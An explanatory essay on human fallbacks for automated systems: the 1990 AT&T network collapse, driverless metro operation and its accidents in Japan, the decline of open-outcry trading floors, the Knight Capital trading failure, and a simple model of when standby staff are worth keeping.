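AT&T had introduced the error itself in a software update meant to give switches faster access to a backup network. *Cause of AT&T network failure* (Neumann, 1990) relays a trade press report in which Larry Seese, the company's director of technology development, said AT&T had loaded the new code into all 114 switches in mid-December. All of them carried the same flaw, though they did not all fail at once.

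Sims (1990) reported in *Computer Failure Disrupts A.T.&T. Long Distance*, for The New York Times, that about half of the long-distance, international and toll-free calls on AT&T's network failed. The trouble lasted nine hours. *All Circuits are Busy Now*, a later paper on the collapse, puts the number of blocked calls at over 50 million. Estimates differ, and one person dialing repeatedly could account for several blocked calls.

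Engineers restored the service. When standard procedures failed, staff at the network operations center in Bedminster, New Jersey, brought in colleagues from Bell Laboratories, AT&T's research arm. They stabilized the network by suspending message traffic on backup links, which gave the processors fewer messages to handle. The next day AT&T returned to the previous version of the software, and its engineers then reproduced the fault in a laboratory and corrected it.

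AT&T still employed operators, who could have told callers how to get through. By dialing a five-digit code first, callers could use the competing networks of MCI and Sprint, which were working normally. But AT&T's operators refused to give out the codes, saying that they didn't know them and that company policy forbade it. The chairman, Robert Allen, later admitted that this had made the problem worse, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AT&T Reaches Out to Public and Apologizes for Breakdown* (1990). The company eventually told operators to give the codes to customers who asked.

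### Why nobody could go back to manual switching

Connecting the blocked calls by hand would have taken about 22,000 A operators working without a pause. This assumes fifty million calls over nine hours, or about 5.6 million an hour, with each operator handling 250 an hour, the middle of the old peak range. The total staff would have been larger, because many calls also needed B operators to complete them and long-distance calls needed specialists.

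The industry had once employed far more operators than that, so the number needed doesn't rule it out. Giving them access to the lines would have been harder. Many of the voice lines between cities may have been intact, but calls reached them through the automatic switches that were failing. Within hours, AT&T would have needed manual switchboards wired to those lines and thousands of people trained to use them. It had closed its last manual local exchange almost twelve years earlier.

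Returning to manual service had been much easier at the start. In 1924 the New York company could give Morgan a manual line because it still had switchboards and operators nearby, but each conversion left fewer of both. Automation also helped the network outgrow manual service. Feigenbaum and Gross estimate that the number of home telephones in a typical medium-sized city grew by more than half in the decade after it converted. A manual fallback would have had to grow with the network, and AT&T had automated largely to avoid hiring that many operators.

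By 1990, AT&T had fully retired the human fallback for connecting calls. The engineers who ended the collapse repaired the network rather than connecting calls themselves. The best substitutes were other machines. The Pacific Stock Exchange, for example, had a trading network that could switch to another telephone company, and it reported little interruption. Rival networks could not have replaced AT&T entirely, because it had about 70 percent of the long-distance market.

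The lack of a human fallback did limited harm that day, partly by luck. It was a public holiday, so many offices were closed. A Federal Aviation Administration duty officer in Los Angeles could not call out, but air traffic control used separate microwave links. Most callers who couldn't get through heard a busy signal or a recorded message and had to try again later, which is a fairly safe way for a telephone network to fail.

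AT&T later had another large failure. After its third major disruption in two years, the company told regulators how it planned to avoid more. The Los Angeles Times' *AT&T Tells FCC of Its Plan to Avoid Outages in Future* describes measures including alarm checks, $150 million for work on the company's power plants, and additional backups for the Federal Aviation Administration.

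## How does a metro run with no staff on board?

By the end of 2023, 60 cities had at least one metro line whose trains carry passengers without a driver or attendant. Metro operators have kept a human backup but moved it off the train. Controllers watch the trains remotely, and staff elsewhere on the line can go to a stopped train and drive it. By contrast, when AT&T's switches failed in 1990, nobody could connect the calls by hand.

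Operators still need these people because a stopped train isn't always safe. Stopping prevents a collision, but it can leave hundreds of passengers in a tunnel, which can be the worst place to stop if there is smoke.

### What the grades of automation mean

The usual scale for train automation comes from IEC 62267, an international safety standard for urban railways. Its five grades, GoA0 to GoA4, depend on which tasks people still perform. The table below combines Senk's summary in *Safety Aspects in Unattended Train Operation (UTO)* (2024) with the fuller version in the Office of Rail and Road's *Goal-setting Principles for Railway Health and Safety* (2024). Senk is chief technology officer of Vienna's metro operator, and the Office of Rail and Road regulates Britain's railways.

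| Grade | Driving | Watching the track | Doors and departure | Emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoA0 | Driver, by sight | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| GoA1 | Driver, while the system keeps trains apart | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| GoA2 | System | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| GoA3 | System | System | Attendant or system | Attendant |
| GoA4 | System | System | System | System, control-room staff or both |

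At GoA2, the driver no longer controls the speed but still sits at the front and watches the track. At GoA3, nobody has to watch the track, so the remaining staff member can walk through the train. At GoA4, the highest grade, the train has no staff on board, but the standard still allows control-room staff to handle emergencies.

### From one station to the next

Under the British guidance, a GoA4 train must be unable to leave a platform until the equipment confirms that all train and platform doors are closed and clear, no emergency alarm is active, and it has detected no obstacle on the track ahead.

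The train also needs permission to use that track. The Paris operator RATP (2016) describes a method in which the train continually radios its position to a computer responsible for one zone of the line. The zone computer sends back a limit, the farthest point the train may reach, which keeps it clear of the train in front. An onboard computer then calculates the highest safe speed at each point before the limit.

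A train that brakes at a rate *b* can stop within a distance *d* if its speed is no more than √(2*bd*). If the brakes reduce its speed by one meter per second every second, a train 200 meters from the limit may travel at up to 20 meters per second, or 72 kilometers per hour. At 50 meters, it may travel at up to 36 kilometers per hour. Real systems also allow for slopes, braking delays and slippery rails.

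A metro with no staff on board uses separate equipment to drive the train and to check its speed. On the Kanazawa Seaside Line in Yokohama, according to the Japan Transport Safety Board's *Railway Accident Investigation Report* (2021), one unit controls the train's motion between stations. Another continuously compares the train's speed with the permitted speed, and slows or stops the train if it is going too fast. If a train loses the data it needs, it brakes to a stop instead of continuing on old information, so the loss delays passengers but should not cause a collision.

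The signals that keep trains apart cannot detect a person who has fallen onto the track. Most new lines prevent such falls with platform doors, which open only where a train has stopped. According to *The Benefits of Full Metro Automation* (2019), published by the International Association of Public Transport (UITP), 87 percent of the stations built on automated lines in the previous decade had these doors. UITP's members include operators and manufacturers. Other lines use sensors that stop the train when something enters the track, but false alarms cause delays. In the Office of Rail and Road's *Responses to ORR’s January 2022 consultation on draft Goal Setting Principles*, a reviewer from the rail safety body RSSB complained of trackside detectors that react to a pigeon.

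At the next station, the doors can open only once the train has stopped in the right place with its brakes on. If a bag blocks a door as it closes, the door reopens and tries to close again. After a set number of failures, the equipment alerts a controller and the doors stay open.

Controllers mostly deal with exceptions, such as a train stopped by an obstacle sensor. Under British guidance, a competent person must then record the suspected cause, how it was resolved, and that it is safe to go on. The train drivers' union ASLEF wanted that person to inspect the scene physically, because cameras have blind spots. The final guidance doesn't specify where the person must be, so a controller can apparently authorize the restart from a desk.

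### How many lines run this way?

The first automated lines were new, so their builders could design the trains, stations and track together and keep other traffic out. Kobe opened its Port Island Line in 1981, and Lille opened its metro in 1983.

Converting an old line is harder because passengers are already using it. Paris converted Line 1 in a project that RATP calls the world's first automation of an existing line without major disruption to traffic. UITP's *Automated metros* credits Paris and Nuremberg with pioneering such conversions in the 2010s and says a growing number of existing lines have followed.

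In 2000, only 13 cities had GoA4 lines, totaling 205 kilometers. By the end of 2023, GoA4 lines totaled 2,279 kilometers, or 11 percent of the world's metro length, according to UITP's *Global Metro Figures 2024* (2025). Two-thirds of the GoA4 length was in the Asia-Pacific region, and Shanghai alone had 174 kilometers.

A study by UITP and the consultancy Roland Berger gives a much lower figure for the same year. It found 1,686 kilometers of GoA4 line, or 9 percent of all metro routes, according to the trade publication Rollingstock World. The study most likely used older data. If 1,686 kilometers is 9 percent of the world total, that total is about 18,700 kilometers, which is closer to UITP's later count for the end of 2021 (18,447 kilometers) than for the end of 2023 (20,453). UITP's later count of automated line at the end of 2021, about 1,720 kilometers, is also close to the study's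 figure.

Definitions may account for some of the gap. UITP's 2025 count includes monorails and small "people movers" if their trains have at least two cars and room for 100 passengers. Its totals for earlier years have also changed. UITP's *World Report on Metro Automation* (2020) gives 1,026 kilometers for the end of 2018, while the 2025 series gives 953.

The newest count is more than 2,300 kilometers for 2025, from *Unlocking the Full Potential of Automated Metro*, a 2026 study by RATP Dev, a subsidiary of the Paris operator. That figure is probably low, because the network grew by more than 250 kilometers in 2023 alone and Riyadh has since opened six automated lines, according to UITP.

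### When a train stops between stations

Operators prepare for a degraded mode, which means running under special procedures while part of the system is out of order. The British guidance covers the main cases in detail, and in nearly all of them a controller has to make a decision.

If a train stalls, it may still be able to move slowly to a station under its own power. Otherwise, staff can walk to it once the controllers have made the track safe, and drive it at low speed from a console that is normally locked away. A controller with a clear view of the track can also drive it remotely, or another train can move it. UITP says that some systems can couple the two trains automatically, which shortens the rescue.

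If there is smoke, a train shouldn't stop at once, because passengers could be left in a tunnel with a fire. When an alarm sounds on board, the controller's screen must immediately show pictures from the right carriage. Pulling the emergency alarm between stations doesn't stop the train immediately either. Controllers send it on to the next suitable place, where staff and emergency services can reach it. They can also make trains skip a station where there is an emergency.

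Trains are not allowed to continue in unattended mode on a section of track if someone is on it or controllers have good reason to suspect that someone is. If someone presses the alarm on a platform with no train at it, the next train has to enter slowly enough to stop before it hits anything.

Passengers sometimes leave a stranded train without being told to. UITP calls this spontaneous evacuation and has published its members' experience with it. People may step into the path of another train or touch the power supply. Under the British guidance, forcing a door open must therefore trigger an emergency stop, cut the electricity and alert the controllers, so that they or the system can stop other trains. An RSSB reviewer worried that without a staff member to reassure them, passengers might panic and make their own decisions.

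The guidance sets no maximum time for help to arrive. Operators need an evacuation plan, with timings, for every part of the line, and it must work at least as well as having staff on board. That can be hard in a long tunnel, where an attendant on a staffed train would already be with the passengers.

Controllers can also make matters worse if they cannot see what has happened. On October 7, 2021, an earthquake shook an unattended train off its concrete track on Tokyo's Nippori-Toneri Liner. *Derailment Accident of an Automated Guideway Transit due to Great Earthquake* (Ishida and Ogawa, 2024) reports that the dispatcher had already pressed a button to stop all trains, and the power had cut off automatically. About ten minutes later, not knowing that the train had derailed, the dispatcher had the power restored to move it to a station by remote control. Sparks flew under the floor and smoke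 entered the cabins. A passenger reported the smoke, and someone bleeding from the head, by emergency phone.

The earthquake caused the derailment, which hurt eight of the 29 passengers. A driver could not have prevented the derailment, but an attendant would probably have noticed that the train was off its track before anyone turned the power back on. Japan's safety board recommended leaving the power off after a strong earthquake until staff have checked the whole line. The investigators also thought it desirable for controllers to be able to see inside the trains.

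### Where the staff went

Besides driving, drivers notice damaged track and severe weather and respond to how passengers behave, according to the Office of Rail and Road. They can also keep a train with a minor fault going until the end of its run. UITP says that automated lines can't keep such trains in service, so operators have to maintain their trains better.

Staff who move around the line do some of this work. Senk says Vienna's plans include operators who constantly patrol the line. Barcelona gives employees several roles instead of one, and a case study from Imperial College London credits this with higher productivity and more satisfied staff and customers. UITP describes jobs that combine customer service, small repairs and periods in the control center.

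A line with drivers needs one for every train in service, but a GoA4 line needs enough staff to reach any train within a reasonable time, so the operator can add trains at midnight without adding drivers. UITP puts the saving in operating costs at up to 15 to 30 percent, though some operators put part of their savings on drivers toward other staff.

UITP gives an availability of 99.1 to 99.9 percent. If that is the share of scheduled time when trains run, the lower figure allows about 11 minutes of lost service in a 20-hour day. An average can hide a few very long stoppages, which is when passengers most need help. Dubai's metro carried 275.4 million passengers in 2024 with 99.7 percent punctuality, according to ITU's *Dubai’s self-driving transport strategy*. These figures show that a busy automated metro can be very punctual, but give little indication of how much of the punctuality comes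 from removing drivers.

UITP claims that automated metros had no fatalities in more than 35 years up to 2019. This probably excludes suicides, since the same publication says that track protection keeps suicides to a minimum, which suggests that some still happen. Automated lines are newer than most others and far more likely to have platform doors, so their record is good evidence that the whole system is safe, but it doesn't isolate the effect of removing the driver. UITP promotes public transport and bases its figures on its members' experience, so independent comparisons would be more convincing.

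The remaining staff have a skill problem like the one Bainbridge described. An RSSB reviewer pointed out that they would rarely drive a train by sight, and that operators would have to maintain their competence and route knowledge.

### Two crashes at the end of the line

Osaka's New Tram ran with staff aboard for its first ten years. According to Japan Trains Live, a railway information site, it began unattended service on October 20, 1991. On October 5, 1993, a train failed to stop at the Suminoekoen terminus and hit the structure at the end of the track. The crash injured more than 200 passengers, according to The Japan Times (2019). It also interrupted unattended service on the line.

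New trains entered service at the same time as unattended running began, so the line's first ten years provided little evidence of how removing staff affected safety.

The 2019 crash on the Kanazawa Seaside Line is better documented. The line had opened in 1989 and, according to its operator, had never had an accident. On the evening of June 1, a train with 25 passengers was due to head back from the terminus, Shin-Sugita, but set off the wrong way. It reached 25 kilometers per hour in about eight seconds and hit the buffer at the end of the track. Seventeen people were injured, twelve of them seriously.

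The Japan Transport Safety Board traced the accident to a broken wire. Two wires carried direction signals to the motors, one for each direction. The outbound wire had rubbed against a metal edge until it failed during an earlier trip that evening. The motors were designed to keep their last direction if they received no new signal, so the train finished that trip and came back without trouble. When it had to reverse at Shin-Sugita, the outbound signal never reached the motors, and they kept driving the train toward the end of the track.

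The equipment on the ground did not detect this because it received its information through a different wire, which correctly showed that the train was set to go outbound. Nothing on the train could detect that it was moving backward in this situation. The fail-safe stop failed because the system could not detect any missing data.

The motor controller's memory function came from trains with drivers, and its safety may have depended on the driver. A driver who felt the train start backward could brake, perhaps soon enough to avoid the buffer or hit it more gently. The safety board concluded that the designers had not studied the differences between staffed and unstaffed trains well enough.

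Help came quickly because the train was at a station. Employees boarded about three minutes after the crash, and an ambulance crew arrived after about fifteen. The last injured passenger was out of the train within 41 minutes. But there were too few employees to record everyone who was hurt, and the company later made contact cards to hand out after similar accidents.

Staff also returned to the trains. Three days after the crash, the line reopened with drivers, running about 60 percent of its usual trains. The City of Yokohama's *金沢シーサイドライン自動運転再開後の状況について* (2019), a progress report, gives the later dates:

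- On August 31 automatic running resumed, with a safety employee on each train.
- On September 6 the trains ran unattended again, while staff watched from the platforms at the ends of the line.
- On October 5 the platform watch ended.
- On December 2, after new trains had arrived, the full timetable returned.

The company had therefore put people back on its trains for about three months. It could do this because the trains could still be driven by hand and the company could find drivers.

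Engineers changed the system so the motors get no power without a clear direction, and the emergency brake comes on if the train moves without one. The ground equipment now reads the same wires as the motors. Meanwhile, Japan's other unattended lines kept running. According to MLIT's *「無人で自動運転を行う鉄軌道の事故防止に関する検討会」中間とりまとめ* (2019), an interim report by a transport ministry panel, their trains would not have moved after such a break.

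### Why London's Docklands trains still carry staff

The Docklands Light Railway in London opened in 1987 with trains that drive themselves, but a staff member still travels on each one. The Office of Rail and Road classes it as nominally GoA3 but says that it could technically operate at GoA4, so the control system does not require an attendant.

ASLEF argues that the Docklands line runs in exposed surroundings, and that adapting existing networks would be complex and expensive. It also says that a staff member on board can react immediately in an emergency. ASLEF has an interest in protecting the jobs of its more than 21,000 members, but the control-room failure in Tokyo lends some support to its argument for on-board staff.

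Glasgow is trying to make unattended running possible on its small underground line. Its operator has bought new trains and signals, built a new control center and added barriers at the platform edge. The line is closed off, so few unforeseen things can enter it, which makes the task easier than on a railway with long open sections.

### Why main-line trains still have drivers

Dozens of cities already had GoA4 metro lines in 2022, so ASLEF was too pessimistic about metros when it thought that year that full automation was unlikely outside very restricted settings, such as airport shuttles. Main-line railways are harder to automate because their trains travel faster, pass through open country and often cross roads. Europe's common specification for automatic driving on main lines covers only trains with a driver on board to supervise.

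One solution is to close off the railway. A study for the Danish Ministry of Transport on running driverless trains on an existing railway called for fences along the tracks between stations, even on bridges, and for sensors that could trigger an emergency stop. That may be practical around a city but would cost far more across a national network.

The alternative is for the train to detect obstacles itself. Europe's Rail's *Results of automatically stabling* (2026) reports trials in a railway yard where equipment consistently detected people at about 50 to 70 meters in good daylight, but still missed some people and objects, mostly in distant or crowded scenes. At the braking rate used earlier, a train can stop within 50 to 70 meters from about 36 to 43 kilometers per hour. From 160 kilometers per hour, it needs almost a kilometer.

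A driver on a fast open line often can't see an obstacle in time to stop. Much of the driver's value comes from other work, such as reporting damaged track or looking after passengers when the nearest colleague is an hour away. Better sensors could take over some of the watching, but the operator would still need a way to get help to the train.

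## Did trading floors close because computers proved reliable?

For most of their history, exchanges matched buyers and sellers by open outcry, in which traders gathered and shouted their orders. Computers now do nearly all of this work, and most of the floors have closed. Computers had to work well before customers would use them, but customers left the floors mainly because trading on a screen was cheaper, faster and open to people far from the exchange. Exchanges also have less reason than metros to keep people close to the machine, because a halt in trading doesn't leave anyone waiting in a tunnel to be rescued.

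### How a floor and a computer match the same orders

A trading floor needed several kinds of people. Brokers brought customers' orders to the pit and looked for the best price. Market makers traded with their own money, offering to buy at one price and sell at a slightly higher one, so a broker could usually find someone to trade with. Exchange officials recorded prices and enforced the rules.

The London Metal Exchange (LME) still works partly this way. Fortune's *Landlines and leather benches* (2025) describes traders on a circle of red benches, known as the Ring, who have five minutes to trade each metal. They sit quietly until the last seconds, then lean forward and shout, keeping one heel against the seat as the rules require. Colleagues behind them relay customers' orders by landline.

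An electronic exchange replaces the shouting with an order book, a list of orders that have not yet traded. Here is a small invented example for one company's shares.

| Order | Price | Shares | Time received |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sells | $10.02 | 100 | 10:00:01 |
| B sells | $10.02 | 200 | 10:00:03 |
| C sells | $10.03 | 300 | 10:00:00 |
| D buys | $10.00 | 500 | 10:00:02 |

Nothing trades yet, because the lowest offer to sell is two cents above the highest offer to buy. This gap, called the spread, is a basic cost of trading, because anyone who bought and immediately sold again would lose it.

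Suppose a new customer wants to buy 400 shares and will pay up to $10.03 each. The computer fills the lowest-priced sell orders first and, at the same price, the earliest. The customer gets 100 shares from A, 200 from B and 100 from C, at an average of $10.0225. C's order arrived first but is filled last because its price is higher. The spread is now three cents.

Some exchanges ignore time and divide a trade in proportion to the size of the orders, a method called pro rata. If the customer wanted only 150 shares at $10.02, the first rule would take 100 from A and 50 from B, while pro rata would take 50 from A and 100 from B. Both methods are in use. A company that applied in November 2026 to open two US options exchanges plans to use one method on each, according to Traders Magazine's *Options Xchange Group Announces SEC Filings to Launch Two U.S. Listed Options* (2026).

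A computer applies such rules exactly and shows everyone the best prices. But as Janzen, Smith and Carter (2013) point out, floor traders knew who they were dealing with and could see orders arriving, information that electronic systems hide. Without it, some traders may be less willing to offer good prices, so we can't tell from theory alone which system works better.

### How London lost the Bund

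The best-known contest between a trading floor and an electronic exchange was over the Bund future, a contract to trade German government bonds at an agreed price on a later date. The London International Financial Futures and Options Exchange (LIFFE) traded it by open outcry, while the Deutsche Terminbörse (DTB) in Frankfurt traded it electronically. Mondo Visione, a financial markets news service, dates the contest from November 1990 to July 1998.

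London kept most of the trading for most of that time, then lost almost all of it within a year. LIFFE had about 70 percent in the summer of 1997, according to The Independent, but only about 30 percent in March 1998 and 19 percent in April. On the day the June contract expired, LIFFE's traders held a minute's silence. They had traded about 31,000 contracts for the next expiry date that day, compared with more than 270,800 in Frankfurt.

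The Independent reported that investors had judged the German system cheaper and quicker. DTB was also extending the system to London and Chicago. LIFFE responded by cutting its fees and planning its own electronic system.

The speed of the collapse makes reliability an unlikely explanation. DTB had been competing for this business for more than seven years, and its computers probably didn't become much more dependable between one summer and the following spring. Traders prefer busy markets, where they can deal quickly and at a good price. Once enough of them had moved to Frankfurt, the rest had a strong reason to follow, whatever they thought of the technology.

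LIFFE argued that people still handled complicated products better than computers did. At the end of April 1998, its trading in short-term interest rate contracts was up 58 percent so far that year. A spokesperson credited open outcry and said the Bund contract was simple enough for the electronic systems of the time. LIFFE's floor closed anyway, and by 2025 the LME had the last open-outcry floor in Europe.

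### How Chicago's pits emptied

The change took longer in Chicago. Open outcry accounted for most of the Chicago Board of Trade's volume until 2003, according to PBS. By February 2015 it had fallen to 1 percent of all futures volume at CME Group, the Board of Trade's owner. CME Group (2015) announced that it would close most of its futures pits in Chicago and New York. It later moved the pits' last day from July 2 to July 6 because it had to correct a regulatory filing.

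Options pits, where traders bought and sold rights to buy or sell something at a fixed price by a certain date, stayed open because they were still busy. But in New York, open-outcry options trading fell by another 53 percent, to 7,500 contracts a day, and CME Group decided to close that floor too at the end of 2016.

CME ran the pits and the computers side by side while customers moved at their own pace, so it didn't have to decide in advance that computers were good enough to replace the pits. This also made the computers less risky to try, because traders could go back to the pit if the screens failed. That protection shrank as the pits emptied. Traders who handled 1 percent of the volume could not have taken on the other 99 percent, just as AT&T's remaining operators could not have connected its blocked calls in 1990.

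Electronic trading also brought in new customers. Raman, Robe and Yadav (2017) found that after US crude oil futures moved to electronic trading in 2006, financial institutions traded far more during the day, and their activity narrowed spreads and made prices more accurate. A floor holds a limited number of people, so even very good floor traders could not have offered the same access.

The computers still had to be reliable, since banks would hardly have sent orders to a system that often broke down. But once the computers worked well enough, small further improvements in reliability probably mattered less than fees and access.

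### What happened when New York closed its floor

The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) kept its floor while automating most of its trading. Just before the pandemic, computers handled about 80 percent of its volume, and the number of floor brokers had fallen from about 2,000 to a few hundred, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Closing of the New York Stock Exchange’s Trading Floor Due to* (2020). Of the people on the floor, designated market makers come closest to having a fallback role, because they must keep trading orderly in their assigned stocks even when buyers and sellers are badly out of balance.

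On March 23, 2020, the NYSE closed its trading floor because of COVID-19 and, for the first time, kept trading electronically without it. When the exchange closed after the September 11 attacks and during Hurricane Sandy, all its trading stopped. The 2020 closure let researchers compare the same market with and without its floor.

*Does Floor Trading Matter?* (Ringgenberg, Brogaard and Roesch, 2025) compared NYSE stocks with similar stocks on Nasdaq, a fully electronic exchange, before and after the closure. If spreads rose by five cents on the NYSE and four on Nasdaq, this method, called difference-in-differences, would attribute only the extra cent to the loss of the floor, because the pandemic would presumably have caused a four-cent rise on both exchanges.

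Researchers found that spreads widened and pricing errors grew on the NYSE relative to Nasdaq. Pricing errors, which are temporary departures of a stock's price from its estimated value, rose by 2 to 6 percent, according to the University at Buffalo's *Not so fast, robots* (2023). An early draft of the study, quoted in Quantpedia's *Do Floor Traders Matter?*, reported the strongest effects around the opening and closing auctions, when trading is least routine.

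About 80 brokers, a quarter of the total, returned to the floor on May 26, and some market makers followed on June 17, according to *The NYSE Trading Floor Reopened* by SIFMA, a securities industry association. Ringgenberg and colleagues used two partial reopenings to look for the cause, and concluded that people who meet in person pass on useful information that algorithms lack. Roesch also thinks customers do better when they can give a broker some freedom in how to trade.

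The study can't fully separate the effects of the closure from those of the pandemic. The comparison with Nasdaq removes shocks that affected both exchanges equally, but the pandemic may have hurt many NYSE companies more than Nasdaq's technology firms that spring. The brokers could not trade, but the designated market makers kept working remotely, so the results measure the value of having people together on a floor, not the value of human judgment in general.

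Some older studies also found that trading cost less on floors. *Automated Versus Floor Trading* found that trading similar stocks in the 1990s cost $14 more per $10,000 traded (14 basis points) on the automated Paris exchange than in New York. *The Economic Value of a Trading Floor* (Handa, Schwartz and Tiwari, 2004) found lower costs for floor trades than for automated ones on the American Stock Exchange. Computers have improved a great deal since then, so these results are weak evidence about trading today.

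### A different result at the end of the day

Hu and Murphy (2020) studied the same closure in *Vestigial Tails?* and found that the closing auction worked better without the floor. This auction sets each stock's final price for the day and accounts for over 10 percent of trading volume.

Most traders had to send their auction orders to the NYSE by 3:50 p.m., but floor brokers could add or cancel orders until ten seconds before the 4:00 close. The exchange published forecasts of the closing price but excluded the brokers' orders until 3:55, so everyone else had incomplete information for five minutes.

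While the floor was closed, the share of the final auction volume already matched by 3:55 rose from 56 to 84 percent. The gap between the forecast price and the final price shrank by about 31 percent. No comparable change occurred on Nasdaq, and the improvements disappeared when the brokers returned.

The closing prices are harder to judge. They moved about 4 basis points further from the last regular trade while the floor was closed, which might suggest a worse auction. But bad prices should make overnight reversals more likely, and reversals were no more likely than before. Hu and Murphy conclude that the closing prices were, if anything, slightly better.

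The brokers' special access explains these results better than any human weakness, because a computer program that alone could change its orders at the last moment would make the forecasts just as unreliable. Hu and Murphy suggest that the access may partly subsidize market-making firms that also work on the floor and must keep spreads narrow during the day. If so, the floor could improve trading for most of the day while the rules that support it make the close worse.

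The NYSE's researchers reported that spreads widened after the closure. But they compared a month of crashing prices with a few weeks of recovery, and the exchange has a financial interest in the answer. Hu and Murphy estimate that the brokers' late orders brought the exchange $52 million to $101 million in extra fees in 2018.

Customers didn't seem to mind the floor's closure much. The NYSE lost little market share during it, according to *Will U.S. exchange trading floors still be relevant post-coronavirus?*, a Reuters report in Lincoln Daily News. Customers may have stayed because they expected the floor to reopen, but a large loss of quality would probably have driven more of them away.

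### What the remaining floors are for

On the NYSE, designated market makers can still run an auction by hand when a stock is hard to price. NYSE's *DMMs Return to the Floor (and to Auctions)* (2021) describes this as adding human judgment to especially complex cases.

The London Metal Exchange (LME) uses the Ring, its open-outcry trading floor, to set its Official Prices, which many companies write into their contracts for physical metal. Each metal has up to 200 possible delivery dates, and the LME considers open outcry an efficient way to trade so many. Some users also like a price that computer-driven speculators have not influenced, according to Kitco's *LME open-outcry trade lives on as SocGen quit sparks no rush for* (2024).

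In 2021 the London Metal Exchange proposed closing the Ring, its trading floor, after operating without it during the pandemic. Users objected, so the exchange kept the Ring for setting Official Prices but left daily closing prices to computers. Only eight firms still took part in April 2025. If too few attend, the exchange can fall back on setting Official Prices electronically, according to FX News Group's *LME to implement extra measures as Ring reopens for trading*.

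US options floors are doing better. The exchange company Cboe opened a new floor in Chicago in 2022, and its rival MIAX opened one in Miami in September 2025. MIAX's chief executive said that people still traded 6 to 7 percent of the market in person, according to Energy Connects' *MIAX Options Trading Floor Kicks Off in Miami Amid Market Boom* (2025). Much of that business consists of complex orders, such as buying one option while selling another. A broker can describe the whole order to several market makers at once and ask for a single price.

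Floors also serve as publicity. In December 2026 Cboe opened a visitor center built around its bell-ringing ceremony, according to Traders Magazine's *Cboe Enhances Trading Floor Visitor Experience with Opening of New Customer Experience* (2026). But publicity doesn't explain why market makers pay to send staff to Miami. They seem to find the business worthwhile, even in a market that averaged 72.8 million contracts a day in the second quarter of 2026, according to Schwartz's *State of the Options Industry* (2026).

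None of these floors stands ready to run the whole market if its computers fail. People work there on the trades that suit them.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On August 1, 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, a large American stockbroker, began sending unintended stock orders. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the failure the following year in an order against the firm.

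Knight had updated the software that sent its customers' orders to exchanges, but a technician missed one of the eight servers, which still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The update reused a signal that had once switched that code on, so the missed server began running the old code when the market opened. The old code no longer detected when it had filled a customer's order, so it kept trading.

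Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes while processing 212 customer orders. The firm lost more than $460 million.

Knight's staff were at work the whole time. Before the market opened, an internal system sent them 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight had not designed those messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. Another system displayed the firm's positions but did not show their limits or raise an alarm, so someone who knew the limits had to notice when they were exceeded. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, and the old code began running on those servers as well.

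A broker in a trading pit can make an expensive mistake, but only as fast as a person can shout, and the trader on the other side may ask whether the broker means it. When Knight Capital's automated trading system malfunctioned, the staff were too slow to be the main protection and didn't understand the fault well enough to correct it safely.

### Who can stop the computers now?

Regulators have responded with automatic limits as well as human supervision. Under a rule the SEC adopted in 2010, brokers with direct access to an exchange must have controls that stop orders from reaching the market if the orders exceed preset financial limits or appear to be mistakes. Knight was already subject to the rule when its software failed. The SEC found Knight's controls inadequate and fined the firm $12 million in the agency's first case under the rule.

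European rules that took effect in 2018 give people a more explicit role. A firm that trades by algorithm must have a kill switch that can immediately cancel all its outstanding orders. While the algorithm is trading, the trader in charge of it and a separate risk-control team must both monitor it in real time, and automatic alerts must reach them within five seconds of a problem. Exchanges must also be able to cancel a firm's orders and halt trading.

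At Knight's pace, a firm would make more than 7,000 trades in those five seconds, before anyone had read the alert, so the automatic limits have to contain the first damage. People can then decide whether to shut down the algorithm, what to do with the shares it has bought, and when to start again.

Halting trading is only partly safe. It prevents new mistakes, but a firm still owns whatever its software bought, and an investor who urgently needs to sell has to wait. Someone must also judge when the market can reopen.

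Markets that no longer have a trading floor have no human fallback for matching orders, because nobody there could take over the work by hand. The duty to notice and stop trouble has moved to trading firms and exchange control desks. At exchanges that still have floors, computers are more likely to stand in for people than people are for computers, as happened in New York in March 2020.

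## When does a person on standby stop improving the outcome?

Knight Capital's staff were at work throughout the failure of 2012, and one of their attempts to fix it made it worse. On a simple reckoning, a standby post is worth keeping as long as

q × r × L + B > f × M + C

The left side is what the person contributes in a year, and the right side is what the person costs.

- q is the number of dangerous machine failures a year.
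- r is the chance that the person prevents the loss when the machine fails. A loss that the machine would have avoided by itself doesn't count.
- L is the loss from each failure.
- B is the yearly value of the residual duties, such as calming passengers or noticing damage.
- f is the number of times a year the person steps in and does harm.
- M is the loss from each harmful intervention.
- C is the yearly cost of the post, including wages and training.

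### A metro example

Suppose a metro is deciding whether to keep attendants on its automatic trains. The numbers here are invented. The attendants cost £12 million a year, the trains have one dangerous failure a year, and the attendants have a 30 percent chance of preventing the resulting loss. For simplicity, we assume they do no other useful work and never cause harm, so B and f are zero.

If each failure costs £20 million, the attendants save 1 × 0.3 × £20 million, or £6 million a year, which is half of the £12 million they cost. If the trains are just as reliable but each failure costs £60 million, perhaps because the line has long tunnels and crowded trains, the attendants save £18 million a year and are worth keeping. They break even when each failure costs £40 million.

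An operator therefore can't decide whether to keep the attendants just by knowing how often the trains fail. If each failure costs £20 million, residual duties worth £7 million a year would justify keeping them. Even at £60 million per failure, the attendants would no longer be worth keeping if they made one harmful intervention a year that cost £7 million. It is also hard to know q for a machine that seldom fails.

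Averages can mislead if failures differ. Suppose nine failures in ten cost £2 million each and the attendants prevent 90 percent of them, while the tenth costs £200 million and they cannot prevent it. Multiplying the average r by the average L gives a saving of almost £18 million a year, but the true saving is about £1.6 million because the attendants prevent only the less costly failures. Calculating the saving separately for each kind of failure and then adding the results avoids this error.

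### Why people get worse as machines get better

The value of r usually doesn't stay the same when the machine improves. Bainbridge gave three reasons why it may fall.

Lack of practice is one reason a person on standby stops improving the outcome. An experienced plant operator changes a setting with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner makes the output swing above and below the target. After a long time only monitoring, the experienced operator may perform like a beginner. Yet a plant in trouble often needs unusual actions, so the person taking over should be more skilled than average.

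Attention also fades. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happened on it. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can replace constant watching, but then someone has to notice when the alarm stops working.

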